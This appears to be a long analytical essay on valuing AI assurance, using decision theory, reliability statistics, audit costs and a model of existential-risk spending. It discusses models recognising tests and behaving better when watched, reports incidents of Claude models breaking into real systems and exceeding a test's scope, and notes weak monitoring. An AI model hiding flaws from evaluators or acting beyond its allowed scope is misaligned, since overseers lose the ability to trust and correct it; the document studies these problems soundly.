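The method comes from statistical decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) separates choosing an experiment, before anyone knows its result, from choosing an action afterwards. To choose an experiment, the analyst lists every result it could give, finds the best action after each, and averages the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result.

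Let a be an action, such as deploying a system, θ the true state of the system, such as flawed or sound, and u(a, θ) the payoff. E stands for an average weighted by probability. Someone who has to act without evidence chooses the action with the highest average payoff. Someone who first learned the truth could choose the best action for each state. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the improvement:

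EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

A real test gives a result z, such as "pass" or "fail", which shifts the probabilities without settling the matter. The value of such a test is the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = Σ P(z) × maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)],

where the sum runs over all possible results. The EVSI can't exceed the EVPI. It can't fall below zero either, because a decision-maker who understands the test can always ignore the result. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of the test to get its net gain, and recommend the experiment with the largest one.

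Payoffs can be measured in units other than money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who must decide whether to adopt a new drug and measures both the benefit of the decision and the loss from further trials in patients cured. If the drug has side effects, the director can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make up for them. A hospital that didn't want to put a price on lives could evaluate the triage system the same way, provided it could also express the system's benefit in lives.

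Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, illustrated perfect information in a 1966 paper by imagining a clairvoyant who sells the answer to a question. No study of that question can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. The paper is reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

In Howard's example, a firm bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. If we scale his numbers so that the firm's best uninformed bid earns $27 million on average, learning its own costs would add $1 million to that average, and learning the lowest rival bid would add $27 million. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth more because the firm can use it to control whether it wins and at what price. So the most uncertain fact about an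 AI system is not necessarily the one most worth testing.

### The triage calculation

If the hospital deploys the triage system untested, and values each death at $10 million, its expected payoff is

0.90 × $40 million − 0.10 × $200 million = $16 million.

If the hospital deploys the system without further information, its expected payoff is $16 million, which is better than the zero it gets from not deploying. With perfect information, it would deploy only a sound system, for an expected payoff of 0.90 × $40 million = $36 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $36 million − $16 million = $20 million.

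The available test catches 80% of flaws and wrongly fails 5% of sound systems. If the hospital deploys after a pass and cancels after a failure, there are four possible outcomes.

| System | Test result | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 0.855 | $40 million | $34.2 million |
| Sound | Fail | 0.045 | $0 | $0 |
| Flawed | Pass | 0.020 | −$200 million | −$4.0 million |
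| Flawed | Fail | 0.080 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value is $30.2 million with the test and $16 million without it, so the test is worth $14.2 million before subtracting its price. Cancelling after a failure is the right response, because 64% of the systems that fail are flawed, compared with 2.3% of those that pass.

The hospital should therefore pay up to $14.2 million for this test. That is nearly twice the $7.4 million ceiling on gradual protection, and far more than the $2.5 million that a budget of 5% of development cost would allow.

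Under Srivastava and Sah's rule, an organisation acts only if its confidence exceeds a level fixed in advance. The rule doesn't specify that level, but it can be calculated here. Deploying breaks even when the chance of a flaw is 40/(40 + 200), or one in six, so if confidence means the probability that the system is sound, the hospital's threshold is about 83%.

The value of the test rises and then falls as the value per death increases. The test is worth $2.9 million at HSE's figure and $20.9 million at the US Department of Transportation's, and its value peaks at $27 million when the value per death is $18 million. Above that, the hospital would not deploy the system untested, so the test is useful only for clearing a sound system, and its value falls because each flaw it misses costs more. A $25 million test is worth buying only if the value per death is between $16.75 million and $23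 million. Below that range the hospital does better to deploy the system untested, and above it the hospital does better not to deploy the system at all.

### When a test is worth nothing

Suppose earlier evidence has lowered the chance of a flaw to 0.1%. Out of 100,000 such systems, 100 are flawed and the test catches 80 of them. It also fails 4,995 sound ones. A system that fails therefore has only a 1.6% chance of being flawed, and deploying it is still worth about $36 million on average. The hospital should deploy the system regardless of the result, so the test is worth nothing. If the hospital cancelled after every failed test, it would lose $1.8 million on average compared with not testing.

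The test is also worthless when the system is very likely to be flawed, because even a pass would not justify deployment.

| Chance of a flaw | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Deploy | $0.2 million | $0 |
| 1% | Deploy | $2.0 million | $0 |
| 5% | Deploy | $10.0 million | $6.1 million |
| 10% | Deploy | $20.0 million | $14.2 million |
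| 16.7% | Either | $33.3 million | $25.0 million |
| 30% | Do not deploy | $28.0 million | $14.6 million |
| 50% | Do not deploy | $20.0 million | $0 |

The test has some value when the chance of a flaw is between about 1.2% and 48.7%. It is worth most when the chance is one in six, the point at which the hospital is undecided. The budget for the test should therefore not simply rise with the danger, since at a 50% chance of a flaw it makes more sense to repair or reject the system than to run this test.

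Assurance has value only if someone is prepared to act on bad news. At a 10% chance of a flaw, the test's entire $14.2 million value comes from cancelling after a failed result. If there is only a 50% chance that the hospital's managers would cancel, the test is worth half as much, $7.1 million. At a price of $10 million, it would then be worth buying for a hospital that was sure to act, but not for this one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this as one way AI evaluation can fail, in which the results are accurate but other priorities override them.

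*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves a general version for companies that evaluate an AI agent already in use. A finding has no value if the best repair is the same whatever the finding. This is obvious when the company can't repair anything, but it can also happen when repair is cheap. Suppose a $5 million rebuild were certain to remove any flaw from the triage system. Rebuilding and then deploying would be worth $35 million, slightly more than deploying a system that has passed the test, so the hospital should rebuild without testing. If the rebuild cost $20 million, it would pay to rebuild only the systems that failed, and the test would be worth $12.7 million.

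Zhang and Esposito also studied a real case, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. The company changed the production system's behaviour only three times in that period, and its change log contains no reference to an evaluation finding. Critical failures rose for six weeks after the April update, then fell. Zhang and Esposito think the company was probably shorter of capacity to fix problems than of information about them, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If they are right, the company should have spent any additional money on engineers rather than reviewers.

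### How much testing to buy

Most tests can be run with samples of different sizes. A larger sample costs more but leaves less doubt, so the analyst calculates the net gain for each size and chooses the size with the highest. Researchers have used this method to plan clinical trials. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising a textbook on health economics, contrasts it with two common ways of choosing a sample size. Some researchers take the grant they expect, subtract the fixed costs and divide by the cost per patient. Others choose the number of patients that would detect an effect of a given size with 80% probability at the usual 5% level of significance. The first approach resembles spending a fixed share of the development budget on assurance, because the money available determines how much evidence is collected. The second ignores both the cost of the trial and how many future patients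 its result would affect.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the method to companies considering trials of AI systems. It recommends against a pilot if the information would be worth less than it costs and nobody has stated another reason for running it. One common design is a shadow run, in which the system works alongside staff but nobody uses its output. This can reveal errors but not business benefits, so it has no value for a decision about benefits, though it may still be worth paying for as evidence about risk.

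A tester can also look at the results as they come in and decide whether to continue. Language models often answer the same question differently each time, so testers usually repeat every question a fixed number of times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the estimated score is precise enough. In nine trials with about 200 questions asked ten times each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs while changing the average score by less than one percentage point. The software stops less readily when a model almost never succeeds, because a single success at a dangerous task may matter a great deal.

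However, a more precise estimate doesn't always help with a decision. If the hospital knows that the chance of a flaw is between 40% and 60%, it can reject the system without narrowing the range. If the range is 15% to 18%, the hospital still can't tell which side of the one-in-six threshold the system is on. More testing might settle that, but the hospital would gain little, because accepting and rejecting the system are almost equally good so close to the threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) includes two rules that are closer to what the hospital needs for its decision. Testers stop when a score is clearly above or below a required level, or when further results are unlikely to show a difference that matters.

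Ending a test whenever the results look good can mislead. A flawed triage system passes the test 20% of the time. If the runs were independent, a supplier that repeated the test up to five times would get at least one pass for 67% of flawed systems, and a hospital that saw only the pass would be badly misinformed. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that the reason for stopping usually doesn't matter to someone who sees all the results and knows how likely each was. To that person, four failures followed by a pass would be strong evidence of a flaw.

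Testers of AI often lack those probabilities. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study systems that write an answer, check it and revise it until it seems good enough. Their stopping rule limits the risk of releasing a wrong answer, no matter how often the system checks its work. In a test on programming tasks, it released fewer wrong answers prematurely than simpler rules did.

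### Combining tests

If the system passes a first test, the chance of a flaw falls to 2.3%, and perfect information is then worth only $4.6 million. A second test with the same accuracy, whose errors are independent of the first test's, is worth $1.7 million, so the hospital should buy it only if it costs less than that.

If the system has failed the first test, a second one like it is worthless, because even a pass would only lower the chance of a flaw from 64% to 27%, which is still too high to deploy. Perfect information would be worth $14.4 million at this point, because the system might be sound. The hospital may therefore want a much better investigation instead of a repeat of the first test.

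The simple rule of stopping when the next test is worth less than it costs can end testing too early, because two tests may be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose the system has passed twice. The hospital would deploy it even if it failed a third test, so a third test by itself is worthless. But after that failure the hospital could run a fourth, and a second failure would raise the chance of a flaw to 56%. The plan to run a third test, and a fourth only if the third fails, is worth about $530,000 before testing costs. Similarly, in Howard's bidding example, learning both the costs and the rival bid adds $29 million, $1 million more than the two separate values combined.

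Two tests may instead be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because they miss the same flaws. If a second triage test used the same patient records and questions as the first, it would probably pass most of the flawed systems that the first had passed. If it also had its own 5% chance of failing a sound system, it would need to catch at least 43% of the flaws that the first test missed to be worth anything. A test that catches 60% of all flaws, including 60% of those the first test missed, is therefore a better second test than one that catches 80% of all flaws but only 20% of the missed ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar point about AI advice, whose value depends on what it adds to a person's own judgment rather than on its accuracy alone.

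Tests that measure different things can together inform a decision that neither could settle alone. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing a model both without its safeguards and with them. A model that is dangerous without safeguards but refuses dangerous requests with them may be fit for use as an online service, but not for release in a form that lets users remove the safeguards. If the model still helps with dangerous requests when the safeguards are on, the company has to strengthen them before any deployment.

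The order of the tests matters too. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest that regulators start with cheap tests and require more expensive ones only if the first results are worrying or unclear. One of their examples is testing whether an AI model can find unknown security holes in software. In the cheapest test, the model is shown which code is vulnerable. If it still can't exploit the hole, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, so testing may stop there. Real attackers get no such hint, so success proves little and would justify a more realistic test.

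Starting with a cheap test usually saves money, but an early signal can make the final decision worse on average, by persuading people to stop looking when further evidence would still have helped. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this for AI advice to people such as doctors, and the mathematics would also apply to a cheap first test. In the paper's model, this can't happen when there are only two possible states, such as flawed and sound, but it can with three or more, and a real AI system can have many different flaws.

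European Union law requires a regulator to weigh what an evaluation reveals against the burden it imposes. Mougan and colleagues call this an open challenge. In principle, a regulator can use the formula for the expected value of sample information (EVSI), but only if it can numerically estimate the probability of a flaw, the accuracy of the test and the payoffs.

### Delay and decisions that cannot be reversed

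A test also takes time. Suppose the triage system's $40 million benefit comes at $1 million a month for 40 months, until a new system replaces it on a fixed date. A six-month test then loses $6 million of benefit whenever the system is sound and passes, which comes to $5.1 million on average. This reduces the test's value from $14.2 million to $9.1 million. If the test took 17 months, it would be worth nothing.

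*Sequential Decisions*, a set of Cambridge University lecture slides, gives the basic theorem for cases where waiting has no downside: it is always better to postpone a final decision if free evidence might change it. When waiting does have a downside, much depends on whether the decision can be undone.

Suppose another hospital's trial will show in six months, at no charge, whether the triage system is flawed, and that a flawed system kills one patient a month for 20 months. Waiting for the trial is worth 0.90 × $34 million = $30.6 million. If the hospital deploys now and can withdraw the system after six months, a flaw would kill six people instead of 20, and deploying now is worth $30 million, almost as much as waiting. But if the hospital can't withdraw the system, deploying now is worth only $16 million, which is $14.6 million less than waiting.

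The same pre-release test can be worth much more for an open release than for an identical model offered as an online service. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download.

Evidence also goes out of date. The interview agent in Zhang and Esposito's study changed noticeably even between software updates, perhaps because the supplier altered the underlying model or because different people applied for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is rough, ranging from one to 21 weeks.

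How often to test again depends on the speed of such changes. When sampling error is small, Zhang and Esposito's formula for the best interval in weeks is

h* = √(2c / (κq)),

where c is the cost of an evaluation, q is how fast uncertainty about the system grows each week, and κ is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty. If an evaluation costs $16,000, and every week since the last one adds $2,000 a week to the expected loss, the company should evaluate every four weeks. If evaluations cost four times as much, it should do so every eight weeks.

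### Models that recognise a test

All these values depend on the tester knowing how often the test catches a flaw. That is harder to know for an AI model that can recognise an evaluation and behave better in it than in ordinary use. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, described signs in 2026 that models could recognise evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

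If a flawed model behaves well during a test, the test misses the flaw, so awareness of being tested lowers sensitivity. For the triage system, with sensitivity s written as a fraction, the value of the test is

$20 million × s − $1.8 million,

where the second term is the cost of false alarms. Halving the sensitivity from 80% to 40% reduces the value from $14.2 million to $6.2 million. At 20% the test is worth $2.2 million, and below 9% it is worth nothing.

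A hospital that overestimates a test's sensitivity can do worse than if it had never tested. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 30%, which is above the one-in-six threshold, so the hospital would not deploy without a test. If it believes the sensitivity is 80%, it will take a pass to mean that the chance of a flaw has fallen to 8%, and deploy. If the sensitivity is really 40%, the chance after a pass is still 21%, which is too high to deploy, and the hospital would lose $9.4 million on average by trusting the test. The rule that information can't have a negative value holds only for people who know how reliable the information is.

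More tests may not help, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the others. If half of all flawed systems could spot every test and pass it, the hospital could never catch more than half of them. Even an unlimited number of free tests, with no false alarms, would be worth at most $10 million, half the value of perfect information.

It may then be better to spend on making the test harder to recognise. Restoring the triage test's sensitivity from 40% to 80% would be worth $8 million. To check for the problem, researchers can vary what they tell a model about its situation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses prompts that tell a model either that its answers may affect its later safety training, or that nobody is monitoring them and they won't be used for training. If the model behaves differently under the two prompts, that would suggest that ordinary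 tests overstate how safe it is. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the tests are accurate, since the model may recognise that both prompts are part of a test.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, to examine safety arguments that rely on tests. In the triage formula, sensitivity is a fixed property of the test, like the accuracy of a blood test. But if a model adapts to being tested, sensitivity also depends on the model, so a figure measured on one model may be wrong for its successor.

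## Why confidence about rare failures is expensive

The triage calculations assumed that the test had 80% sensitivity. The cost of reaching 80% depends mostly on how often the flaw causes an error. A tester will soon notice an error that affects one patient in ten, but could check thousands of cases without seeing an error that affects one in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that n trials pass without a failure is

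(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run like this would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each trial costs $100, mostly for someone to check the answer, the bill grows quickly.

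| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $100 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $300 million |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does.

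In the triage example, a flawed system that treats 100,000 patients before it is withdrawn kills 20 of them, or one in 5,000. Testing it on 8,000 past cases would cost $800,000 and have an 80% chance of revealing at least one fatal error, provided the reviewers recognise every such error. If the system instead treated 10 million patients and the flaw still killed 20, the harm would be the same, but an 80% chance of detection would require 800,000 cases and $80 million. That is four times what perfect information would be worth to the hospital. Random testing can therefore cost too much even when a flaw is worth finding.

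### Flight software and self-driving cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight-control software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that test equipment for such systems was so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten copies.

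Butler and Finelli also calculated that slow systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3. AI models share some of this advantage, because testers can run thousands of copies at once, and faster than real patients arrive. But they warned that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For a triage system, a doctor may have to read the patient's record.

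Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running without failure for the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance for the next 9,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

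Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

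Since then, companies have started to collect the miles by carrying passengers. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025. That is plenty for comparing injuries with those caused by human drivers, but too little to settle much about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about one death over the same distance.

### Ways round the limit

Nobody has found a way to break the rule of three, but testers can run fewer trials if they use other information. Each way of doing so replaces the missing trials with an assumption.

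Prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the hospital already knows that the triage system is either sound or has a flaw that kills one patient in 5,000, and that the chance of the flaw is 10%. About 23,600 cases without a death from the flaw would then lower that chance to 0.1%. This number is enough only because the hospital has ruled out rarer flaws. A flaw that killed one patient in a million would go unnoticed in the same 23,600 cases 98% of the time.

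Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models, which Anthropic argues makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The main weakness of this argument, which the company lists among its limitations, is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

Testers can also focus on the cases where failures are most likely. If all the triage system's fatal errors fell on the 1% of patients with unusual symptoms, 150 cases from that group without a fatal error would be as strong evidence of safety as 15,000 such cases chosen at random. But the hospital would have to know which group to test, and the tests would miss any flaw that affected only other patients.

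Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer some help with this choice in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each demands, and used the results to estimate the abilities of 15 language models. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model reaches only level 2, the model will probably fail. The method predicted results on individual questions better than the alternatives they tried, especially for new kinds of task. A hospital could use something similar to pick the cases its system is most likely to get wrong. But the ratings measure what a task demands of a model's abilities, so they would be less useful for finding a model that can do a task properly but chooses not to.

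A third possibility is to extrapolate from frequent failures to rare ones. Programmers fix each bug as they find it, and the failure rate falls in a pattern they can try to extend. Butler and Finelli tested this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the standard for flight control after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

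Extrapolation is more useful for less demanding targets, such as one failure in 100,000, but it still depends on rare failures having the same causes as common ones. A self-driving car that has fewer minor collisions will probably also kill fewer people, but an AI agent's small coding errors may be much weaker evidence of whether it would ever sabotage its user's work.

Formal proof avoids sampling because it covers every input that fits its assumptions. But it only works if someone can state the desired property precisely. Engineers can prove that a program never misses a deadline, but no one has a mathematical definition of an urgent patient. A proof about a design also doesn't apply to a machine set up differently.

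It may therefore work better to prove something about a simple backup. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, studied a system with two channels. The main channel, A, is very reliable. The other, B, is simple enough for engineers to argue from analysis of its code that it is perfect. The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

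P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 10,000 uses and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million uses. Testers can support the figure for A with 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3 million for the whole system. For triage, B might be a fixed rule that sends anyone with dangerously low blood oxygen straight to a doctor, though it would protect only the patients whom the rule covers. The 1% is still an expert judgment. Having two teams write the same program would not work as well, because Butler and Finelli found no way to show that such programs fail independently at these low rates.

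The last option is to release the system gradually and watch it. If the hospital withdrew a flawed triage system after the first death it caused, the flaw would kill one person instead of 20. If staff recognised only one in five such deaths as the system's fault, the flaw would kill about five. Staged release assumes that people notice failures quickly, that they can withdraw the system, and that the first failure is bearable. It also tests the system on real patients instead of test cases. If a hospital had no failures in its first 1,000 patients and no other evidence that the system was safe, then by Littlewood and Strigini's formula it should expect a failure nine times out of ten before reaching 10,000. It would need some other reason for confidence before expanding that fast.

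### When trials are not independent

Counting trials can exaggerate the evidence. A tester might generate 3 million prompts by filling in 3,000 templates with different names and places. If only the template affects whether the model fails, the tester has in effect run only 3,000 trials, and can rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 but not one in a million.

Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they don't pick their inputs at random, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. Someone who can send a million automated prompts to a model that fails once in a million should expect to find about one that makes it fail. The attacker can then reuse and share that prompt, and the failure rate for anyone who uses it may be close to 100%.

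Ordinary use changes too. A triage system tested in summer will assess different patients during a flu epidemic. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI company can change a product's risks without altering the model, for example by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. They warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

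Two investigations in 2026 show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed the fourth. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

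The first search suggests a rate of one in 47,000, and the second about one in 120 million. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often the models would do this in use, because all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the models had no comparable opportunity.

The UK AI Security Institute got a very different figure when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. Those 43 runs provided more evidence about this danger than millions of ordinary conversations would have. But nobody can turn the 21%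 into a rate for everyday use without knowing how often users create similar conditions.

### What outside audits cost

Audits take a different approach from repeated testing. Brundage and colleagues estimate prices for their four levels of assurance. Much of the extra money at higher levels pays for checking what auditors take on trust in a cheaper audit.

| Level | Estimated price | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
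|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2 | About $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
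| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They call these loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". Automation and reusable tools might lower the prices, but auditors may also need more compute as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. The prices for the top two levels are especially speculative. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with enough investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

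So a company can't yet buy the highest level of confidence at any price. The estimates are also small compared with the companies' other costs. Anthropic spends $5 million on compute in a little over an hour, at the rate Epoch AI estimated for summer 2026. If the estimates are roughly right, shortages of methods, trained auditors and access are probably bigger obstacles than the fee.

Spending more on tests does not reveal problems in systems the tests do not cover. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that correctly finds a company's best-known product well controlled but misses an internal model with broader permissions. Paying for ten times as many tests of the product would reduce uncertainty about it but leave the internal model unexamined.

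### Low risk without high confidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why spending on assurance and the resulting confidence should be measured separately. The company concluded that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It supported this with four weaker arguments, based on its earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained the current models, and its direct assessment of them. It said each argument alone made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

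Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. But they add little to one another if a model that recognises when it is being tested can invalidate several of them at once. Anthropic warned that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. They also thought Anthropic's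 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

The review was itself a fairly cheap form of assurance. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

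METR had reached a similar judgment a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreeing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because those models could not do very much. Confidence of this kind requires little spending, since a model that can't carry out an attack is safe in that respect whatever its aims. But this reason for confidence weakens as models improve, so Anthropic could double its assurance budget between one model and the next and still have less reason for confidence in the newer one.

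Tests used to put an upper limit on a model's abilities can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend in AI progress and on information from Anthropic.

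More access can bring bad news as well as reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was a much deeper examination of whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

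The public could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of readers' confidence therefore has to rest on METR's judgment, whereas its staff could examine the evidence itself.

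## Valuing the risk of human extinction

The hospital's calculations put a price on 20 deaths. Economists have used a similar price, about $10 million per life, to estimate how much a country should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Their estimates range from nothing to most of what people consume, depending on how much they think spending reduces the risk and how they value gambles with large stakes.

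Stanford economist Charles Jones made the best-known of these calculations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high, so similar spending might be worthwhile.

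The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody showed that 4% was the right amount for Covid. Jones and two colleagues found in an earlier paper that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

### Consumption now or survival later

Jones models a typical person who has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of the period, perhaps ten years from now, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, worth V in units of well-being. The person chooses x to make

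u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

as large as possible, where c + x = y. Here u(c) is the well-being that comes from consumption, and β makes the future count a little less than the present. At the best choice,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the well-being gained because spending that dollar on safety makes survival more likely. This is the same marginal rule, with well-being in place of money.

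If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

Here, the elasticity is the elasticity of the extinction probability, and the value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. Multiplying the risk by the value of life gives an expected loss, so this is the earlier rule that the best spending equals the elasticity times the remaining expected loss.

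For a rough answer, Jones uses numbers that he considers low. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. He takes the risk to be 1% and the elasticity to be 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or about 1.8% of GDP a year. The result is proportional to each input, so an elasticity of 0.001 would give 0.18%. Nobody has measured this elasticity.

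### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The elasticity also changes as spending rises, so the full model needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the total risk to 0.75%.

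Optimal spending in the model is still 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even though the return seems poor. That is about $4.7 trillion a year for the United States, and it would lower the risk to 0.67%.

The gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the recommended level of spending, more than 27 times the figure in the rough case. The other two inputs are lower than in the rough case. The remaining risk is 0.67%, and the value of life is about 102 years of consumption because people will be ten years older when the danger comes, discount the future, and have less to consume after paying for safety. The much larger budget therefore depends on a curve that Jones chose without data on what AI safety spending achieves.

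| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
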